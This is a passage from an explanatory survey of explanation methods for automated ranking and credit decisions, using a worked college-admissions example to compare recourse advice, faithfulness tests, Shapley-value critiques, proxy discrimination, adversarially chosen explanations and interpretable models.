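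In other runs, people could exceed the advice or fall short of it. When there were fewer newcomers than places, the cut-off fell, so the advice was reliable but some people had worked harder than they needed to. Fonseca and colleagues found that the cut-off was rarely stable across their simulations.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to give advice that stays valid for a set number of rounds. This would help Kat if she needed two years to improve. The simulation includes people who give up, wait before reapplying, or manage only part of the change. One part of the system learns what score people should aim for as the competition changes. Another works out how each person could reach that score, favouring features that are easier to change.

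Advice based on the last cut-off was only about 40% reliable in this simulation. The new method could reach 80% or more, but it had to set harder targets, so fewer people met them and reapplied. The targets became harder still when the advice had to last for five rounds instead of one. Ceccon and colleagues describe their recommendations as guaranteed for the chosen period, but they acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof that the training will find such a solution. The evidence comes from simulations, including one that starts with real credit data, and does not guarantee the outcome for an applicant.

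In *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025), Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi instead match many applicants with many providers, according to how much each applicant would have to change and how many places each provider has. They also consider moving places between providers, taking the cost into account. If a second college had room for someone with Kat's marks, sending her there could be better than having her compete with Fay again. But the colleges would have to cooperate, and Kat would have to want to go.

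### What could the college truthfully promise?

The college can safely tell Fay, "This year, an essay mark of 4 would have got you an interview if everyone else's marks had stayed the same." It can check this by changing her mark and running the ranking again. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU court suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result, which is also a statement about a past decision. The condition about everyone else's marks matters because, without it, Fay and Kat could each receive a letter that would be true if only one of them had a higher mark, but not if both did.

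If the letter mentions next year, it should say that the score needed may change and that other applicants are receiving similar advice. The college could do better by keeping records. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that decision-makers measure reliability and use it to tell people how uncertain their chances are. Kat could then learn how many past applicants reached the target score the college gave them and how many of those got an interview, which would help her decide whether another year of work is worthwhile. A college without such records should admit that it doesn't know how often applicants who reach the target get an interview.

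Osi would have needed at least four more points, spread over two or more marks, to get in this year. This is discouraging news. Naming one weak mark as the area to work on would be kinder in the short term, but Osi could lose a year by following that advice.

The college can promise a future interview only if it is willing to hold a place. It could tell both Fay and Kat, "If you reapply next year with a score of 4.4, we will interview you." If the newcomers' scores matched those of this year's top four, five people would have 4.4 or more, and the college would need a fifth interview slot to keep its promise without turning away the newcomer who matched Dia.

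## How can anyone check that an explanation is faithful?

The college can rerun the ranking to confirm what it tells Fay about her essay. It would be harder to check a claim that Kat's essay was the main reason for her rejection. A better mark on either the essay or the SAT could have got her in, and neither a rerun nor the formula shows which was the main reason.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes that nobody has access to the true reason for a model's prediction, so an explanation can't be checked against it directly. Researchers instead change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should.

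### Three tests

Let s(x) be the model's score, given the input x, for the outcome being explained, such as a rejection. A higher score means stronger support for that outcome.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests explanations that give each feature a number. Someone chooses a range of changes, I, to the input and calculates

infidelity = average of [ φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]²

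Here φ·I is the change in score that the explanation predicts, found by multiplying each feature's number by its change and adding the results. The remaining term is the actual change in score. Lower infidelity is better.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the other two tests in 2020. They apply to a set R of features that an explanation names as the reasons:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

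comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

An explanation does well if its sufficiency score is low, meaning that the named features alone nearly reproduce the outcome, and its comprehensiveness score is high, meaning that support for the outcome falls when those features are removed.

To apply these tests to Kat, let s be 1 if she is rejected and 0 if she gets an interview, and replace any removed mark with Bob's. Suppose the letter gives her SAT mark as the reason. If she keeps only that mark, she is still rejected, so sufficiency is 0. If she keeps everything else, she gets an interview, so comprehensiveness is 1. Both scores are perfect, but a letter that gives her essay mark, or both marks, as the reason also gets perfect scores. The tests rule out a letter that gives her GPA, which gets the worst possible score on each, but they can't distinguish between the other three letters.

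The result also depends on whose marks replace Kat's. With Eli's SAT result she would get in, but with his essay mark she would only tie with him and lose. Comprehensiveness therefore supports the SAT letter and not the essay letter when Eli's marks are used. With Dia's marks, it supports the essay letter instead.

Infidelity is a different kind of check, which measures how far an explanation's predictions are from what happens when we change the inputs. If we replace Kat's marks with Bob's one at a time, changing the SAT result or the essay removes the rejection, but changing the GPA doesn't. The numbers 0, 1 and 1 for GPA, SAT and essay predict this exactly, so their infidelity is 0, although they add up to two rejections. Kat's Shapley values for being rejected, −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, add up to one rejection but have an infidelity of 1/9.

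### Three explanations that each win a test

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega construct a case where each test rates a different explanation as the most faithful. A model with four features gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Three explanations each assign numbers to the features and list the two with the highest numbers as the reasons.

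| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Reasons named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing features 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. The first explanation gives exactly these numbers, so its infidelity is zero. But its two largest features, 1 and 2, score only 1 by themselves. Features 2 and 3 together score 7, the highest of the three pairs, so the second explanation is best on sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 1 and 2 and lowers the score from 20 to 1, so the third explanation is best on comprehensiveness.

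All these numbers are exact, so more data or better estimates would not remove the conflict. A company that chose its test after seeing the results could report any of the three explanations as the most faithful.

Such conflicts also occur outside constructed examples. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two faithfulness tests for written explanations from language models. In 48% of cases on the ECQA question set, averaged over four models, the tests disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful.

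### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues break each test down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a match between the explanation and the model's response, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published tests in this form. Like comprehensiveness, one of them counts a drop in the model's score as a match, but it removes the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, and averages the drops.

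Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement between tests. People might mean different things by faithfulness, they might measure the same thing with different errors, or they might share a general idea and fill in its details differently. They argue that the third best explains the disagreement among these eight tests. Every test compares a claim with the model's outputs, but the explanation usually doesn't make clear what the claim is. "Your SAT result and your essay" could mean that those two marks were enough to get Kat rejected, or that she would have got in without them. The sufficiency test checks the first claim, and the comprehensiveness test checks the second.

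If this is right, anyone who uses a test has to justify it by the form the explanation takes, the rules that apply to it, and what people need it for, because nobody can find a single correct test by studying the mathematics.

Researchers can also check the faithfulness tests themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed measuring a test's "diagnosticity", the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring this requires pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known, so the researchers compared random explanations with non-random ones. A test that can't tell these apart is useless, but passing this check doesn't show that a test can choose between Kat's SAT result and her essay, since neither is a random reason.

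### How a bank proposed to choose its reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to a procedure from the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the principal reasons in adverse action notices. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, and the bank later applied for a patent. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
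2. Group features that measure much the same thing, such as different records of late payment.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's among the groups.
4. Report the groups with the largest shares.

The score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the borrower defaults to the chance that they don't. Nair and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on simulated credit card customers, each described by ten features, using a neural network that rejects anyone whose chance of default is above 25%. Their first rejected applicant has a 29.4% chance of default. Her short credit history accounts for 59% of the difference in score from the reference, and her recent credit inquiries account for 36%.

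The second applicant shows why the grouping matters. Before grouping, the two largest shares are the number of accounts 30 days overdue (31%) and the total amount overdue (29%), so a letter listing two reasons would include much the same reason twice. After grouping, late payments account for 76% and credit history for 30%, while balances slightly offset them.

Shanklin and colleagues think some references suit this setting better than others. The notice explains why the lender refused someone it might have approved, so it should compare the applicant with the standard for approval. A reference near the pass mark also helps applicants see where they fell short. The official comment on Regulation B allows such a reference, but it also allows the average of all applicants, so the legal argument is weaker than the practical one.

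The bank's procedure allows a reference profile near the approval limit, but the demonstration uses a much safer one, with a 1.6% chance of default. The first applicant's log-odds of default are 3.24 above that reference but only 0.22 above the limit. About 93% of the difference that the explanation divides up therefore goes beyond what she needed for approval.

Even with a reference near the pass mark, the choice of comparison group can change the main reason given. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), the first of whom also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, give an example in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. A simulated applicant has a recent serious late payment and is using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. With the same model, the main reason is late payment when the applicant is compared with a broad group of people who barely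 passed, but revolving credit use when the comparison is with people who passed despite payment histories more like the applicant's.

The other open choice is how to credit features that work together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries instead.

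But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason named in the notice. If the lender had recorded the wrong credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

The tests from the start of this section give different results here too. Late payments and inquiries score best on sufficiency because they preserve 5.5 of the total 9.5 on their own, more than any other pair. Late payments paired with either credit history or credit use score best on comprehensiveness, because removing either pair lowers the total by 7.

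Ranking features by what each would change alone doesn't solve the problem, because it can miss joint effects. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two features is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason, although together they explain the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting does not determine how to treat joint effects. Regulation B does not specify how to divide an effect that two reasons share.

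### Applicants who could not exist

Some of the altered inputs in these tests, like some of ShaRP's hybrid applicants, describe people who could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a credit record that lists a balance, a limit and the percentage of the limit in use. The percentage is calculated from the balance and the limit, so changing only one of the three numbers produces an impossible record.

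Nair and colleagues warn that when features are strongly correlated, mixing two people's values can produce combinations unlike any in the model's training data, and that the model's predictions for these combinations are unreliable. A large change in the score may then show only that the model responds erratically to strange inputs. Text poses a similar problem because deleting the words listed in an explanation may leave something nobody would write.

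This doesn't affect the college, which applies the same formula to every combination of marks. But a learned ranker's training data might not include any applicant with top grades and the lowest possible SAT result, so its score for such an applicant would be poor evidence about Kat.

Changing related features together, as the bank does, avoids many of these combinations. The explanation then can't show which feature in a group mattered, but an applicant may not need that much detail. Another method is to remove a feature from the training data and retrain the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that the people who need explanations often have no access to the model, so they couldn't retrain it. Retraining also produces a new model, which may rely on other features instead.

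### How often do explanation methods disagree?

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

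The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. They measured feature agreement (the share of top features that two explanations have in common) and rank agreement (the share that are also in the same position). For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words, meaning that more than 90% of the words in one list were missing from the other or in a different position.

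The methods agreed more on a dataset about criminal defendants, but it had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. Even on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On images, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of top regions, so the amount of disagreement depends heavily on the task.

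More recent studies of credit data also find differences between explanation methods. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for a credit-risk model, but there were only 17 features, so two random lists would share about six. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh for SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that several versions of SHAP gave the same top ten features on a German credit dataset, and that LIME's top ten included six of them. These lists describe whole datasets, so they don't show how often different methods would give the same applicant different main reasons, which matters more for a rejection letter.

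Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't necessarily mean that one is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods make the same basic choices, including the reference and the way of altering inputs. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) helps separate such differences from plain inconsistency. When the researchers grouped a numerical feature such as age into bands, SHAP's explanations changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. They attribute part of this to how the methods are defined. Shapley values must add up to the output, so any change in the output must be assigned to some feature, whereas LIME can absorb it in a constant that isn't tied to any feature. But when they explained the same case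 repeatedly, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. That variation is a problem because the reasons an applicant receives could depend on which run the lender used.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out that explanation methods can agree and all be wrong. It treats strong disagreement as a warning to do more checks before trusting any single explanation.

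Sometimes explanations differ because they come from different types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model on 24 datasets and found that SHAP could attribute identical predictions to different features. Each explanation might be faithful to its own model. An employer could therefore change the reasons applicants receive by switching to another type of model, without changing who gets rejected.

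In 2022, practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to people with machine learning experience and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### When the contributions add up

Pliatsika and colleagues, who built ShaRP, compared explanation methods on rankings using a measure they call fidelity. It checks whether the contributions add up to the actual outcome:

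fidelity = 1 − |actual outcome − outcome rebuilt from the contributions| / Z

For a rank, Z is the length of the list. ShaRP's explanation of Texas A&M's place among 189 computer science departments adds up to 33.54, and the department's actual rank is 34. The difference is 0.46, so the fidelity is 1 − 0.46/189, or about 0.998.

Pliatsika and colleagues report average fidelity across their datasets of 0.94 to 0.98 for LIME, 0.97 to 1.00 for SHAP and 1.00 for ShaRP. An older method, HIL, scored 0.85 on the data about computer science departments and between 0.14 and 0.64 on other data. These figures are for explanations of scores, and ShaRP was the only method they could also test on ranks.

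Fidelity is useful for finding bad approximations. When Pliatsika and colleagues made ShaRP faster by limiting which combinations of features it considered, its fidelity for ranks fell as low as 0.81. But high fidelity is very weak evidence that the reasons are right, because many different sets of numbers have the same total. If someone swapped the Systems and Theory contributions for Texas A&M, Theory would wrongly appear to be the department's greatest strength, and fidelity would still be 0.998. Exact Shapley values always add up to the right total, so a perfect result mostly shows that the program added correctly.

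In Kat's case, a program that used the wrong tie rule would misstate the shares for her marks, but the shares would still add up to −1, so the program would get a perfect fidelity score.

Pliatsika and colleagues also measure how closely two explanations agree, using the order of the features, the overlap between the top two features, and the distance between the numbers. ShaRP's explanations of Texas A&M's score and of its rank put three of the six pairs of areas in opposite orders. Both explanations can have high fidelity despite this disagreement because one explains the score and the other explains the rank. A department that wanted to know about its rank could therefore get an accurate explanation of its score instead.

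Last, they check whether departments with similar figures and ranks get similar explanations. ShaRP's rank explanations did best here, while SHAP gave almost identical explanations to departments with similar figures even when their ranks were far apart. This is a good reason to prefer ShaRP for explaining ranks, but similar explanations for similar candidates are not always a sign of faithfulness. Dia and Fay differ by one essay point, but only Dia has an interview, so a faithful explanation of who made the top four has to be different for each of them.

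## When do post-hoc explanations mislead, and would a readable model avoid it?

Suppose the college replaced its formula with a learned ranker and told Kat that her essay had lost her two points compared with Bob's. Even if that explanation is exact, it doesn't imply that a slightly better essay would have raised her score, though she would probably conclude that it does.

### Exact numbers and wrong advice

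Imagine two learned rankers that score applicants on the essay alone:

| Essay mark | 2 (Kat) | 3 | 5 (Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the first ranker | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score from the second ranker | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Under both rankers, Kat's essay contributes −2 to her score relative to Bob's. But one more essay point would raise her score under the first ranker and lower it under the second. The attribution compares her mark only with Bob's, so it doesn't show how either ranker scores the marks in between.

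Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is very general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the shares add up to the whole difference from the reference cases, as Shapley values do. Linearity means that if a model only adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if it were explained alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method often used on neural networks, both have these properties.

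In the theorem, someone sees only the attribution and has to say how the output responds to a small change in one feature, for example whether it rises or falls. Let specificity be the chance that they correctly say "rises", and sensitivity the chance that they correctly say "falls", each for the model on which they do worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. No method of interpreting the attribution can guarantee better results than these.

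The theorem has two conditions. First, some of the reference cases must lie outside the range of the small change, as Bob's 5 does when Kat asks about moving from 2 to 3. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any way near the applicant and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but the college's weighted sum doesn't. With a weighted sum, Kat can divide her essay's share of the score difference, −0.6, by the difference between her essay rating and Bob's, −3, to get the weight, 0.2.

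Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might not matter for models that people actually train. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval, and three image datasets. They then changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test of whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and two other methods that only examine the model near the example sometimes did much better on tables, but no method beat guessing on images.

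Some uses of SHAP are still valid despite these results. "Your essay counted against you compared with Bob's" is true under both imaginary rankers, but it is a mistake to treat that statement as advice, as rejected applicants are very likely to do.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on altered inputs to find out. They work out how many runs this takes if the model's output can't change faster than its input. By their formula, five random trials would have about a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a similar chance. A program can do that many, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

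Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, set a different test. Suppose Kat knows the general type of model and its output for her. Many models of that type would give the same output, and an explanation should rule some of them out. It counts as informative only if the remaining models are less complex as a set than before, by a standard measure of how flexibly a set of models can fit data. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, but it becomes informative if she also knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general, but they become informative if she knows that the output doesn't change too fast.

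They conclude that without such assurances, current local explanations are "meaningless". That goes too far for someone in Fay's position. If she is told "An essay mark of 4 would have got you an interview", she learns almost nothing about a complex model as a whole, but she does learn what would have changed her own result. The remedies they propose would still help her. A developer could disclose how simple or stable the model is, or confirm that an explanation also holds for people with slightly different marks. Then she would know whether a 5 would have worked too.

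### Irrelevant features with large shares

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang object even to exact Shapley values. Their example is a small decision tree with four yes/no features, written as 1 or 0. The output is 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection, and it rejects an applicant whose four features are all 0. Changing only her first feature would not change the decision. Yet that feature has a Shapley value of 0.1719, the largest in magnitude, while the other three have −0.1198 each.

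This happens because the Shapley value also depends on hypothetical applicants. Three of the sixteen possible applicants get an interview, and all three have 0 on the first feature, so knowing only that someone has a 0 there doubles their chance of an interview from 3/16 to 3/8. The feature gets credit for this even though it can't help an applicant whose other features are all 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the outcome whatever values the other features take, and minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. In the example, the only minimal sufficient set contains the last three features.

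By this definition, Kat's GPA is irrelevant to her rejection under the college's original formula, because with her SAT result and essay mark she would have missed the top four whatever her GPA. But her GPA still gets a share of +1/3 when Bob is the reference and Kat loses ties.

It seems wrong to call that share an error, because her GPA did offset some of what she lost elsewhere, though not enough to change the result. Unlike the logical definition, a Shapley value gives credit for partial help. Which is better depends on whether Kat wants to know what counted for and against her or what was enough to keep her out.

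Shapley values in the decision tree can also be partly defended by their sign. The first feature has a positive share, so a letter listing only what counted against the applicant would correctly name the other three. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence, partly because an irrelevant feature can also have a larger share than a relevant one with the same sign. They checked every possible model with four yes/no features and two outputs, except the two models whose output never changes. The last column of the table divides their counts by the 1,048,544 cases they examined.

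| Problem | Models with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a share other than zero | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| It does so with the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has a share of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest share | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The percentages of models are higher than the percentages of cases because a model counts if even one of its sixteen possible inputs has the problem. Trained models aren't a random sample of all possible models, so neither column predicts how often a lender's letters would mislead. Larger models can have the problem too. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes/no features.

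Someone who needs to know which features were sufficient for a decision can compute them directly. Marques-Silva and Huang also describe minimal sets of features that could reverse the outcome if changed. Kat has two such sets, her SAT result alone and her essay alone. A set that guarantees her rejection must include a feature from each, so it has to contain both marks. These answers are exact, but they can require a lot of computation for large models.

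### When credit moves between a cause and its proxy

A proxy is a feature that carries much the same information as another, as a postcode may for race. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that SHAP can hide discrimination by dividing credit between a protected attribute and its proxies according to how they correlate rather than what each one caused.

Whether this happens depends on how the method fills in missing features. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a minority group, and they all live in a postcode where nobody else lives. A ranker takes two points off their scores. The average applicant loses one point, so a group member loses one point more than average, and the explanation divides this difference of −1 among the features. The table compares three rankers that deduct the two points in different ways.

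| What the ranker penalises | Shares if missing values ignore the correlation | Shares if missing values respect it |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | group 0, postcode −1 | group −1/2, postcode −1/2 |
| Group only | group −1, postcode 0 | group −1/2, postcode −1/2 |
| Both equally | group −1/2, postcode −1/2 | group −1/2, postcode −1/2 |

If the method respects the correlation, it gives identical explanations for all three rankers, so nobody could tell which rankers use group membership directly. More proxies make this worse. With four perfect proxies instead of one, the method would attribute only a fifth of the result to group membership, even if the ranker used nothing else.

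In this example, a method that ignores the correlation shows which feature the ranker uses, because it tests combinations that no real applicant has, such as a member of the group living elsewhere. But it gives group membership a share of zero under the first ranker, although every member of the group loses two points. ShaRP's standard method works this way, so if it attributed nothing to race, an auditor could not conclude that the ranker treats racial groups equally. In a more complicated ranker, a share of zero would not even show that the ranker does not use race, because a feature's effects in different combinations can cancel out.

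The three rankings give every real applicant the same score, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one of them. Training might produce any of the three, and a routine update could change the factor blamed in an explanation from race to postcode without changing anyone's result.

Grouping related features, as Wells Fargo's procedure does, avoids this, because group membership and postcode together get −1 in every row of the table. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping by proving that standard attributions can fail with a single set of correlated features, even for very simple functions. But a combined share can't show whether the ranker used group membership itself.

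An auditor can look for discrimination with two tests that don't need any attribution. Comparing the two groups' scores reveals the two-point gap under all three rankers. Changing only each applicant's group membership and rerunning the ranker shows whether that feature directly affects their scores.

Explanations may also be less accurate for minority applicants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that simple approximations such as LIME's are systematically less faithful to the model for applicants whose risk factors combine in complicated ways, and that minority applicants may be among them.

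### Explanations chosen by one side

All these mistakes can happen when everyone is honest. But a company that has rejected someone may also prefer an explanation that nobody can challenge, because that person might use it to complain or sue. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish such adversarial situations from cooperative ones. Developers looking for faults in their own model, for example, want the most revealing explanation.

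A 2020 study by Slack and colleagues, cited in *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), showed that a biased model can be given innocent-looking explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue, more troublingly, that a company doesn't have to cheat. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the company can choose among many defensible ones. The company chooses the model first, then the explanation method, its settings and the reference cases.

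In their experiments, four methods gave markedly different explanations of one model's prediction for the same person. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. In a simple invented example with two population groups, changing the reference cases from one group to the whole population shifted almost all the importance from one feature to another.

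The college has the same freedom with Kat, because the main reason for her rejection depends on which comparison it chooses. If she had grounds to challenge how the college marked her essay, it could give her SAT score as the main reason instead.

Bordt and colleagues also question whether explanations can build trust in this setting. People who explain themselves repeatedly have a reason to be truthful, because others will eventually notice if they aren't. An applicant usually gets one letter and never deals with the college again, so the college has less reason to worry about being caught.

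A regulator could specify the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group before anyone knows who will be rejected. Yadav and colleagues add a way to verify that a company has followed these rules while keeping its model secret. The company first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which hides the model from outsiders but prevents the company from changing it later. With each explanation, the company also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient confirm that it ran the agreed method on the committed model without learning anything more about the model.

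Yadav and colleagues built such a system for LIME. For neural networks on three standard datasets, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. That is fast enough for rejection letters, but the proof shows only that the company followed the procedure. The company still chooses the model before committing to it, and LIME may describe that model badly. For a ranking, the company would also have to commit to the other applicants' data, because an explanation of Kat's rank depends on that data.

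Outsiders could instead check the explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of applicants, pooling the decisions and explanations that applicants received. It treats each explanation as a simple rule that should match the model's decisions for similar people. The auditor counts how often the rule disagrees with the model for those people, and then how many applicants received explanations with too many errors.

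This works only if enough people fall in each region. If an explanation covers one applicant in 10,000, the auditor needs about 10,000 applicants to find even one other person to test it on. The regions also shrink quickly as features are added. If an explanation covers only applicants who are among the half closest to Kat on each of 20 independent features, it covers about one applicant in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed can be unreasonably large, and they conclude that pooling results will not work for typical models with many features. Their proof doesn't apply to Shapley values, which have no clear region of this kind.

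They recommend giving an independent auditor more access to the model. Bordt and colleagues agree access helps, but think it makes the company's explanations redundant. An auditor who can run the model on invented applicants can test it for discrimination directly, using cases the company did not choose.

This is convincing for audits, and it fits how Pliatsika and colleagues used ShaRP on the moving-company rankers, where the investigators chose the method. It is less convincing for an individual. An auditor may establish that a ranker treats groups fairly without looking at Kat's file, but Kat would still need to know which of her marks to check. For that, she needs facts the college can't select to suit itself, such as the marks on file and the results of changes she asks it to test.

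### Equally accurate models that reject different people

Even when a neutral auditor has full access to a model, other models may be equally reasonable choices. Developers often find several models that predict equally well overall but disagree about some individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

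Bordt and colleagues trained two models on diabetes data. One was a linear regression, a weighted sum like the college's formula, and the other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The models performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of their predictions. If two lending models agreed that often, the choice between them would change the decision for 60 of every 1,000 applicants. Even where the diabetes models agreed, their explanations could differ.

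Counterfactuals have the same problem. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, even though both models had made the same decision about the person. An applicant who followed the advice could therefore still be rejected because the lender had since switched to an equally good model.

In all these cases, an explanation can be faithful and still be arbitrary, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls a deeper obstacle than unfaithfulness. If two rankers are equally accurate and only one rejects Fay, her letter can describe that ranker perfectly without mentioning that the other would have selected her for an interview.

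A better explanation method can't solve this, but an organisation could run each application through several equally accurate models and see whether they agree. If they all reject Osi, the college can be more confident in its decision. If they disagree about Fay, the college could have someone read her file and should tell her the result was close. This costs more, and someone still has to decide which models to include.

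### Rudin's alternative

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An interpretable model is one that people can read directly, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. Günther and colleagues recount that she objected to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong".

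Earlier research that Günther and colleagues cite supports her in one respect, by showing that SHAP recovers the workings of a model that only adds up a separate effect for each feature. Günther and colleagues suspect more generally that if a model has useful post-hoc explanations for everyone, it must already be simple. If they are right, post-hoc explanations work best on models that people could have read anyway.

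The usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, applies only if the ranker predicts something. The college's formula doesn't predict anything. It applies the college's own definition of merit, so replacing it with a neural network would not make it more accurate, because there is no separate right answer to match.

The UK's liver allocation scheme is different because it estimates how long patients will survive. If a simpler model predicted survival less well, some livers might go to patients who would benefit less, and a clearer explanation would not make up for that.

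For data in tables, a readable model may lose little accuracy, but the evidence is limited. In the diabetes comparison, a weighted sum and a random forest differed little, and Bordt and colleagues also report similarly low errors for both on a breast cancer dataset. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that models trained on tables are often quite simple, even when they are neural networks. These observations date from 2022 and concern standard research data. An employer with thousands of varied CVs could lose more accuracy by using a weighted sum, and would have to measure the loss on its own records. It should look especially at candidates near the cut-off, where two models with the same average accuracy can select different people.

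If the loss is small, a readable ranker avoids several of the problems above. Kat could see from the formula that a better essay always helps. She could also recalculate her score, so the college could not easily give her a reason that contradicts its formula. An auditor could see at once whether the ranker used race.

A readable model would still leave some problems. A formula that penalises a postcode can disadvantage everyone in a minority group, and someone has to compare the groups' results to measure the effect. Two readable models can also be equally accurate but reject different people. Their differences would be easier to see, but a company could still pick the model whose reasons suit it best. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to readable models, but in 2022 they knew of no research testing such models where the two sides had opposing interests.

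### Labels for rankings

A readable ranker doesn't help applicants who never see it. Some researchers have therefore proposed publishing a label for a ranking, like the nutritional label on food. Pliatsika and colleagues describe one that Yang and colleagues designed for rankings based on a scoring formula. Its "Recipe" section gives the weights, and its "Ingredients" section lists the features that correlate most strongly with the ranked outcome.

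The table shows what these two parts might look like for the college. The last column measures how closely better marks go with better places in the printed ranking. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Feature | Weight | Correlation with rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPA | 40% | 0.25 |
| SAT | 40% | 0.82 |
| Essay | 20% | 0.82 |

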